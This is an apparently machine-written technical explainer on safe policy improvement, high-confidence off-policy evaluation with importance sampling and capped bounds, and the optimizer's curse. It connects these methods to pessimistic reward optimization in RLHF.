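# From high-confidence safe policy improvement to pessimistic reward optimization in RLHF

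## Why can a policy that looks better on past data turn out worse?

Safe policy improvement is a family of statistical methods that use recorded data to replace a working decision rule with a new one. These methods return a new rule only when the data show, with high probability, that it is no worse than the old one. Researchers developed most of them between 2015 and 2019 for uses such as digital marketing, dialogue systems and medical treatment. Pessimistic reward optimization is a more recent practice in training language models. The trainer learns a numerical reward from human judgements, then optimizes the model against a deliberately cautious estimate of that reward. Both approaches address the same statistical problem, which is that choosing the option with the best estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high.

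### Policies, returns and recorded data

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act so as to collect reward. At each step the program finds itself in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

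$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

The performance of a policy, written $\rho(\pi)$, is the average return it would earn over very many runs. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, as do the examples below.

A hospital that has treated thousands of patients under one protocol has many trajectories, which record each patient's condition, treatment and outcome. The policy that generated these records is called the behaviour policy. Often it is also the baseline policy, the trusted rule now in use that any replacement must match or beat. The two can differ, for instance when the data come from an old randomized trial and the hospital has since adopted a different protocol. Learning from a fixed set of records, with no further trials, is called offline (or batch) reinforcement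 learning. It is appealing when live trials are slow or dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear and a bad update could stay in force all that time.

Records hold outcomes only for the actions people took. If doctors gave drug A to nearly every patient over seventy, the data contain very little about drug B in that group. To estimate how a policy that prescribes B would perform, an analyst must either give extra weight to the few B cases or fit a model that predicts the missing outcomes. In long sequences of decisions, the usual learning update computes the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow. An extrapolation error at one step can therefore spread to others, as *Is One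 Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains.

### Picking the highest estimate

Leave extrapolation aside for a moment and suppose that the estimates are as good as anyone could ask. There are ten candidate policies, each truly worth 0.5. An analyst estimates each one independently, with no bias and with normally distributed errors of standard error 0.1. Any single estimate is right on average. The analyst then picks the highest. The largest of ten independent standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the winning estimate averages

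$$0.5 + 1.54 \times 0.1 \approx 0.65,$$

while the winning policy is still worth 0.5.

Suppose the analyst also has a baseline worth 0.55, and knows that value almost exactly from long use. Every candidate is worse than the baseline, but each estimate has a 31% chance of exceeding 0.55, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 97.5%. An analyst who switches whenever a candidate scores higher than the baseline will nearly always switch, expecting to gain about 0.10 but actually losing 0.05.

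Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in decision analysis; economists know a close relative as the winner's curse. It does not depend on normal errors or on equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves it in one line. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate, let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $i'$ be the option that is truly best. Then

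$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because $v_{i'}$ is the largest true value, and the right one holds because $\tilde v_{i^*}$ is the largest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression has a mean of zero, so the first has a mean of at least zero.

The overstatement grows only slowly with the number of options. With normal errors, it is 0.56 standard errors for two equal options and at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard errors for $n$ options, which is under 5.3 even for a million. Real differences between the options shrink it. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, put it at 0.54 standard errors for three options spaced one standard error apart, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. Positively correlated errors also shrink it, because an error shared by every option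 doesn't change their ranking.

An analyst can fix this version of the problem by estimating the winner again on data that had no part in choosing it. The new estimate then averages 0.5. But this works only if the new estimate is unbiased, and estimates from a fitted model usually are not. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. They then applied a published method that fits a predictive model of employment and uses it to score the new placements, and the method estimated gains of around 60%. They also constructed cases in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even though the model predicts accurately on held-out data and the analyst uses separate samples for choosing and for scoring. Separate samples remove shared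 noise, but two models of the same form can still be wrong in the same direction. Of the 55 papers they found in *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies, all but two used this kind of model-based evaluation.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared several learning algorithms by the values they assigned to their own policies, which were too high on every task. In simulated humanoid environments, one algorithm, D4PG, "deceptively looks to produce the best policy, while actually being the worst". The two algorithms that performed better both try to stay near the behaviour policy, which D4PG does not do.

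### The same problem with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these ideas to language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each response. Most analyses treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the return is the reward of one response. In the standard pipeline that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. This model becomes the reference policy and serves as the baseline.

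Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the developers ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to a hidden reward $r$. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences enter the formula. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can never fix an absolute level of quality, only how much better one response is than another. The learned reward $\hat r$ is the function that makes the recorded choices most probable:

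$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_i^{-}$ the other. In practice $\hat r$ is itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

The last stage trains the policy to earn a high learned reward without moving too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

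$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the responses the new model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The problem has an exact solution, in which $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$. If $\hat r$ is too high by $3\beta$ for some response, the odds of that response against any correctly scored one therefore rise about twentyfold.

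RLHF has the same problem as choosing among the ten policies. Each response's estimated reward contains some error, and training shifts probability towards the responses with the highest estimates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens. The KL penalty keeps training from searching all of them. Drawing $n$ responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL divergence from that model of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a divergence of 10 corresponds to picking the best of roughly 60,000 responses, which is far fewer than $10^{470}$ but still far more than ten.

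Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turn this correspondence into a bound. In their model the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the learner has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The gain in true reward over the reference policy is then at most

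$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This has the same form as the $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ in the earlier example, with the KL budget replacing the logarithm of the number of options. The number of comparisons, $M$, enters only through a logarithm, so going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 22%. Increasing the KL budget faster than $\log(pM)$ adds no guaranteed gain and increases exposure to errors in $\hat r$. The scaling law fitted the experiments closely ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%), but a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and human annotators may be noisy in ways that are harder to model.

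Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimized against a smaller proxy model, the gold model's score first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise alone cannot produce this pattern.

That fall is usually called overoptimization. In the ten-policy example, the winner did worse than its estimate, but it was no worse than the other nine. If every estimate has the same amount of independent normal noise, a higher estimate still means a higher true value on average, though the difference is smaller than it seems. For true reward to fall, the errors must be larger, or biased upwards, where the search ends up. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives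 a minimal example with two actions whose estimated rewards are nearly equal, where the slightly higher estimate is also much less certain. Plain maximization picks that riskier action for a negligible gain in estimated reward. In a language model, the risky actions are responses unlike any the annotators compared.

### Certify the policy, or penalize the uncertainty

One solution is to leave the search unrestricted and then test the result. The developer computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from data that the search did not use, and deploys the candidate only if the bound clears the required level. Otherwise, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues outputs No Solution Found and the baseline stays in use. The other solution is to change what the search maximizes by lowering each option's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is. Pessimistic RLHF does this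 by including the penalty in the training objective.

The ten policies show how certifying the winner differs from penalizing every estimate. Take the baseline of 0.55 and a 95% lower bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. The analyst can certify the winner by collecting fresh data of the same quality and requiring a new estimate above 0.714. A policy with a true value of 0.5 passes this test 1.6% of the time. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract a penalty of 0.164 from all ten original estimates and switch if any of them still beats 0.55. The chance of a bad switch is then about 15%, down from 97.5% without the penalty. This is still three times the 5% error rate of a single 95% bound, because any of the ten candidates could pass by chance. The penalty also leaves the order of the ten unchanged, since all of them are equally uncertain. It is more useful when uncertainties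 differ, because it then steers the search towards options that the data support, whereas a final test can only reject a bad candidate.

The formal condition behind certification is short. The user names a performance level $\rho_-$ and a tolerable error rate $\delta$, and Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the policy $\pi$ it returns satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) < \rho_-\big) \le \delta.$$

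The probability runs over the data. If many teams each collected their own data set and ran the algorithm, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them should expect to receive a policy below the level. No Solution Found never counts as an error. Later work compares the new policy with the baseline $\pi_b$ directly and tolerates a margin $\zeta$:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

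where $M^*$ is the true environment, which the algorithm never sees. Laroche and colleagues work with this $\zeta$-approximate form. With a baseline of 0.55, $\zeta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it asks for a policy worth at least 0.53 in 95 data sets out of 100. A "safe improvement" may therefore be a slight deterioration. And an algorithm that always hands back the baseline satisfies the condition perfectly, which is why *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports how often a method returns a strictly better policy alongside how often it returns a worse one.

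"Safe" here means only "not worse than a stated level". Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this performance guarantee from a guarantee that the policy avoids dangerous states, and point out that safe policy improvement assumes the baseline is safe. If the hospital's old protocol led to an overdose in one patient in a thousand, a new protocol with the same overdose rate can pass. A protocol that doubles the rate can also pass if it does enough good elsewhere to keep up the average return.

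## How can a new policy's performance be bounded before anyone runs it?

Certifying a new policy requires a lower bound on its performance, but the only data available may come from a different policy. Researchers call computing a bound from such data high-confidence off-policy evaluation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reweight the recorded returns so that their average estimates the new policy's performance, then subtract a margin for sampling error.

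### Reweighting the records

Suppose the hospital's old protocol randomly gives drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and 40% of patients recover on A and 70% on B. A new protocol would give each drug to half the patients, so 55% would recover. The analyst doesn't know the recovery rates, but can estimate the new protocol's result from the old records by importance sampling, which counts each B patient 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each A patient 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. On average, the reweighted recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.55, which matches the new protocol's true rate.

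A trajectory with $T$ decisions gets one such ratio per decision, and its importance weight is their product:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. The full probability of a trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each drug. But a patient responds to a drug in the same way whichever protocol chose it, so those factors cancel and the analyst needs no model of the disease. The weighted return $X = w(\tau)R(\tau)$ is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance:

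$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_b}[X] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau|\pi_b)}\,R(\tau) = \rho(\pi_e).$$

The last step requires $\pi_b$ to give some probability to everything $\pi_e$ might do. If the new protocol uses a drug C that nobody ever prescribed, the sum leaves out the trajectories that include it, and the average comes out too low. Because returns are never negative, these omissions can't make the average too high, so a lower bound remains valid.

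The product can be very large. If the protocol draws a drug afresh at each of ten visits, a patient who got B every time has a weight of $5^{10}$, nearly ten million, and the old protocol produces such a patient once in ten billion. Almost every data set lacks such a patient, so its average is a little too low, but the very rare data set that includes one has an average that is far too high. Thomas and colleagues drew 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316, and the largest possible value was over a billion.

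### Capping the largest values

Standard bounds are too loose to be useful here. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin from the sample mean that is proportional to the largest possible value, and on the mountain-car data it gives a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the sample variance, gives −129,703.

The solution in the 2015 paper is to choose a threshold $c$ and replace each $X_i$ by $Y_i = \min\{X_i, c\}$. Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on $\rho(\pi_e)$. The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, so the billion drops out of the calculation. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

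$$\rho(\pi_e) \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the $n$ capped returns and $V$ their sample variance. The square root is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The middle term guards against what the sample variance can miss, such as a rare value near $c$ that didn't turn up in the sample, and it shrinks faster, as $1/n$. The factor $\ln(2/\delta)$ is the cost of confidence, 3.69 at 95% and 5.30 at 99%.

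For $n = 1{,}000$ trajectories, $c = 5$, $\bar Y = 0.6$, $V = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the middle term is 0.043 and the square-root term is 0.086, so the bound is about 0.47. With only 200 trajectories, the two terms grow to 0.216 and 0.192, and the bound falls to about 0.19. The middle term is now larger, which is typical of small samples.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of $c$. Raising it to 100 in the example with 1,000 trajectories would make the middle term 0.86, more than the whole estimate. Setting it too low reduces the estimate by capping too much of the real performance. It must also be chosen without using the data that go into the bound, since otherwise the capped values are no longer independent and the proof fails. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a twentieth of the trajectories to choose $c$ and compute the bound from the rest. On the mountain-car data, the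 best threshold was around 100 and the bound was 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191. The best of the older inequalities they tried gave a bound of 0.055.

Another test used a marketing simulator built from a large company's website data. The old policy for choosing advertisements earned 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 visits, and the new one earned 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. So the method worked, but it needed data from millions of users, and even then the bound confirmed less than half of the 12% gain.

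### Tighter bounds and what they assume

The capped bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it needs more data than methods that do. Student's t-test treats the sample mean as normally distributed and subtracts $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\sqrt{V/n}$ from it. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, this gives a bound of 0.55 instead of 0.47. If the baseline is worth 0.5, an analyst would deploy the new policy using the t-test but keep the baseline using the capped bound. The capped bound would need about 4,200 trajectories to reach 0.55 if the mean and variance stayed the same.

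The central limit theorem makes normality a good approximation for large samples, but with heavy tails "large" can be very large. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap avoids assuming normality. It draws perhaps 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, computes the mean of each, and takes a low percentile of those means after correcting for bias and skew. Its assumption is that the spread of the resampled means resembles the spread that fresh data would show. (This is the statistician's bootstrap, and has nothing to do with the baseline bootstrapping of Laroche and colleagues.)

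In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared the capped bound, the t-test and BCa on a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values, computed a 95% lower bound from each, and counted how often it exceeded the true mean over 100,000 trials. The capped bound never exceeded the mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. Thomas (2015) reran the experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a million trials and samples as small as five, and found that BCa's error rate was above 5%, though usually close to it.

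The t-test is conservative on small samples because the data are skewed to the right. A sample whose mean is too high usually contains some very large values, which also inflate the variance and so lower the bound. But this gamma distribution has a fairly light tail. A draw exceeds ten times the mean about once in 23 million, whereas the mountain-car sample contained a value more than 1,600 times its mean, so the experiment is better evidence about moderately skewed data than about importance weights.

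Skew in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose a policy earns a return of 1 except in one run in a thousand, when it earns 0, and the analyst has 200 runs of that policy, so every weight is 1. With a probability of 82%, the sample contains no failure. The sample variance is then zero, and the t-test and the bootstrap both put the lower bound at 1, above the true value of 0.999. Both methods are therefore wrong in 82% of data sets instead of the intended 5%. When the sample contains no failure, the capped bound with $c = 1$ gives 0.957, because its middle term doesn't vanish with the variance. The other two bounds are too high by only 0.001, but that is the entire failure rate, which matters to a hospital if a failure is an overdose.

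### Why long trajectories need so much data

The variance of a weighted return depends on the average squared weight, and each squared weight is the product of the squared ratios along the trajectory. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one picks the first about 66% of the time. The average squared ratio is then about 1.1 at each step. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ over ten steps and $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$ over a hundred. If the return is always 1, estimating the new policy's performance with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 160 trajectories of ten steps, or 1.4 million trajectories of a hundred.

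This is known as the curse of horizon, and it can occur even when the data cover every action well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a behaviour policy that acts uniformly at random and a new policy that is deterministic. With two actions and 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches the new policy's choices at every step, and the rest get a weight of zero.

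Thomas found an extreme case in a small gridworld, where an agent moves between squares on a board. One trajectory occurred about half the time under the new policy but had a probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-47}$ under the old one. That trajectory contributed more than half of the estimate's expected value, but no real data set will ever contain it, so the estimate is far too low in practice even though it is unbiased. The resulting lower bound is safe but useless, because a much better policy cannot pass.

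The sample variance is a poor guide to how unreliable the estimate is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the weight is roughly log-normal, with a variance that can grow exponentially in the number of steps. It reports a simulation of 100,000 episodes in which the measured variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance. This happened because the episodes that contribute most of the variance were too rare to appear. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) objects to the t-test on similar grounds, because the variance estimate also relies on importance sampling. It uses a margin that depends directly on the average squared weight $M_2$. For returns of at most 1, this margin is $\sqrt{(1-\delta)M_2/(\delta n)}$. With $M_2 = 13{,}800$, 1,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, the margin is about 16, far larger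 than the maximum return of 1.

### Ways to reduce the weights

A reward cannot depend on later actions, so it need not be multiplied by their ratios. Per-decision importance sampling weights the reward at step $t$ by the first $t$ ratios only. In the hundred-step example, this lowers the average squared weight of a reward at step 50 from 13,800 to about 117, but leaves the weight of a reward at the last step unchanged. In Thomas's gridworld tests, a version rescaled to keep the estimates positive usually had a mean squared error 1.5 to 15 times lower than ordinary importance sampling, with the largest gains where rewards were spread evenly over the trajectory. He also applied it to a marketing problem from another company with at most ten visits per user, where 100,000 trajectories were enough for a lower bound of 0.00447 clicks per visit, above the old policy's 0.00432. That is a twentieth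 of the data used in the earlier study, though the shorter horizon and the different company probably explain part of the reduction.

Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of trajectories, reduces the estimate's variance much more but introduces bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is simply the return observed under the old policy. When the new policy was worse than the old one and data were scarce, Thomas's bootstrap bounds on this estimator were too high far more often than the nominal 5%. He argues that this does little harm in a test for improvement, since such a bound still tends to lie below the old policy's performance. The argument works when the old policy is the baseline, but if the data came from a policy better than the current baseline, a bad candidate could pass. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized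 Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound that accounts for the bias, but only for problems with one decision.

A doubly robust estimator adds a fitted model of the returns and uses the weights only to correct the model's mistakes. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the estimate runs backwards from the end of the trajectory:

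$$\hat v_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}\Big(r_t + \gamma\,\hat v_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the model's prediction for an action and $\hat V$ is its average over the new policy's actions. The weighted $\hat Q$ cancels $\hat V$ on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, provided that the analyst fits the model on separate data. If the model is good, the term in brackets is small, so large weights have less effect on the estimate. But the ratios still compound through $\hat v_{t+1}$, which magnifies noise that no model can predict. Strict confidence bounds also apply to this estimator, but the same paper describes them as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations in practice.

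To remove the exponential growth, the analyst has to stop comparing whole histories. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the problem to the overlap between the trajectories of the two policies, which shrinks exponentially with length. The overlap between the states they visit may shrink much less. If a patient's present condition is all that matters for the future (the Markov property), the sequence of drugs that led there is irrelevant, and the weight can be

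$$\frac{d_t^{\pi_e}(s_t)}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. There is now one action ratio instead of a hundred. But nobody records the state probabilities, so the analyst must estimate them, and errors in that estimate enter the result. Combining estimated ratios with a fitted value function can reach the best possible precision in large samples if both converge fast enough, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. That is a weaker promise than a bound that holds for 1,000 trajectories. The method also needs the recorded state to be complete, whereas the original product of ratios remains valid when the policy sees only part of the true state.

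Other methods do not use weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) considers all the value functions that are consistent with the data up to sampling error, and uses the lowest performance among them as the bound. This requires the true value function to belong to the chosen family of functions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment. It needs less data but gives only approximate bounds, because resampling does not correct a model of the wrong form. *PERRY* (2025) builds intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) still described high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped.

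### Looking at the data more than once

The 2015 bound holds for a sample size fixed in advance. In practice, analysts often recompute it after every batch of data and stop as soon as it exceeds the baseline. Each computation has its own 5% chance of error, so after ten of them the guarantee that all are correct has weakened from 95% to 50%.

An anytime-valid bound, or confidence sequence, holds at all sample sizes at once with probability $1-\delta$. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs one by betting. For each possible value $v$ of the new policy's performance, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next weighted return will exceed $v$, at odds that are fair if $v$ is correct. If $v$ is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore rule out $v$ as soon as its gambler reaches 20 dollars,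 and the lower bound is the smallest value not ruled out.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) removed the need for a known limit on the weights and allowed the behaviour policy to change during data collection. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses these confidence sequences to find the best policy in a set. All this work concerns contextual bandits, which involve a single decision per case, so it does not address the horizon problem. Language models still face that problem when a whole response is treated as one decision, because the response's probability is a product over tokens and its weight behaves like that of a long trajectory. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that even with only one decision, the weights become large wherever the behaviour policy rarely took an action that the new policy favours.

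### What the records must satisfy

Importance sampling needs the probability with which the old policy chose each recorded action. An advertising system can log this probability, but a doctor can't, so it has to be estimated, which makes the guarantee approximate. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If doctors gave drug B mainly to patients who looked frail, and frailty isn't in the records, reweighting will make B look worse than it is, and collecting more data of the same kind won't fix this.

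The bounds also assume stationarity, meaning that future patients will arrive, respond and recover as patients did when the hospital collected the records. Thomas considers this the main drawback of his methods. Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "safe" for algorithms that assume nothing beyond a fixed environment, and call those that use the t-test or BCa "semi-safe". They point out that if the environment drifts, falsely assuming normality may be a smaller error than assuming stationarity. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, the strict bound is 0.08 lower than the t-test's. If the new policy's true return fell by 0.1 between recording and deployment, the fall would outweigh that extra caution, and collecting more old trajectories would not reduce it. Because of such changes, advertising firms commonly retrain their policies every day. But a bound that uses only recent records has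 fewer trajectories, so its margin is wider.

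## How does a learner search for a better policy without invalidating the guarantee?

The bounds described so far are valid for a policy that the analyst fixed before looking at the data. A learner instead compares thousands of candidates on the same records, and some of them will score well by luck. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al.) therefore divides the records into two parts, using the smaller part to choose a single candidate and the larger part to test that candidate once.

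### One candidate, one test

Suppose the search covers two policies, both slightly worse than the required level $\rho_-$, and the analyst tests each on all the data with a 95% bound. Each test wrongly passes its policy up to 5% of the time. The analyst returns a policy if either test succeeds, so the chance of returning a bad one can be as high as 10%, or $2\delta$ in general. With twenty bad policies it could be 64% if the tests were independent, and when policies have continuous settings there are far more than twenty candidates. This is the multiple-comparisons problem.

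To keep the guarantee valid, the algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose one candidate policy $\pi_c$, then computes a lower bound on $\rho(\pi_c)$ from the test set. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns $\pi_c$. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found.

The proof is short. For any given training set, the candidate is a fixed policy, and the test trajectories had no part in choosing it. The bound is therefore valid for that candidate, and a bad candidate passes with probability at most $\delta$. Averaging over all possible training sets gives

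$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\rho(\pi_c) < \rho_-\}\,\Pr(\text{test passes } \pi_c \mid D_{\text{train}})\Big] \le \delta.$$

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the search works. The search can use any learning algorithm, try a million policies or rely on biased estimates. A poor search produces poor candidates, which usually fail the test, so the user gets fewer improvements but the result is no less safe.

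The 5% is a share of all runs, including those that end with No Solution Found, so the share of bad policies among those returned can be much higher. Suppose a weak search produces a candidate just below $\rho_-$ in nine runs out of ten and a good candidate in the tenth. The bad candidates pass 5% of the time and the good ones pass half the time. The algorithm then returns a bad policy in 4.5% of runs and a good one in 5%, which satisfies the guarantee even though nearly half of the returned policies are below $\rho_-$.

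The guarantee also covers only one test. If a candidate fails and the analyst adjusts the search and tries again on the same test set, the error rate can again rise to $2\delta$. It can be even higher if the adjustment used information from the test set, because the second candidate then depends on the data used to test it.

The test set gets the larger share because confidence bounds need a lot of data. In the earlier example, 1,000 trajectories with capped returns averaging 0.6 gave a bound of 0.47. With the same average and variance, the bound would be 0.45 from 800 trajectories and 0.39 from 500. Splitting the data equally would therefore lower the bound about four times as much as using one-fifth for the search. But the one-fifth split leaves only 200 trajectories for the search.

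### Choosing a candidate that can pass

Searching only for the highest estimated performance often selects a policy that has large importance weights and fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the result of the test. They take the average and variance of the capped returns from the training set, but calculate the margin using the number of trajectories in the test set. In the example, the bound from 200 training trajectories is 0.19, but the predicted bound for a test on 800 is 0.45, so the candidate is worth testing if the required level is 0.4.

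Write $L(\pi)$ for this predicted bound and $g(\pi)$ for an estimate of the policy's performance. The search maximizes

$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} g(\pi) & \text{if } L(\pi) \ge \rho_-,\\ L(\pi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Among policies predicted to pass the test, the search selects the one with the highest estimate. If none is predicted to pass, it selects the one with the highest predicted bound. Suppose a second candidate has an estimate of 0.8, but its weighted returns have a variance of 16 and need a cap of 20. Its predicted bound is 0.20, which is too low to pass, so it scores 0.20. The first candidate is predicted to pass, so it scores its estimate of 0.6. The algorithm divides by the sum of the importance weights when it computes $g$. This makes $g$ biased but doesn't affect the guarantee, because the test doesn't use $g$.

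The objective already discounts uncertain policies, but the discount is estimated from a small sample. Maximizing the objective over many policies therefore selects one whose predicted bound is too high. Thomas and colleagues report that when data are scarce, the search tends to find a policy that is predicted to pass the safety test easily but then fails it.

Their remedy is to keep the candidate near the initial policy $\pi_0$. The search considers only mixtures

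$$\mu_\alpha(a|s) = \alpha\,\pi(a|s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a|s),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever $\pi$ is. Mixing also limits the importance weights when $\pi_0$ generated the data. In the hospital that gives drug B to 10% of patients, a new protocol that always gives B has a ratio of 10 at each visit, and a patient who got B at all ten visits has a weight of ten billion. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio is 1.9 and the weight about 600.

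A small $\alpha$ prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements, so the algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For each value of $\alpha$, it runs the search on all parts but one, computes $f$ for the resulting policy on the part it left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. It then takes the $\alpha$ with the highest average score and runs the search again on the whole training set. Cross-validation takes a lot of computation, since each value of $\alpha$ requires up to 20 searches, and it matters less when data are plentiful.

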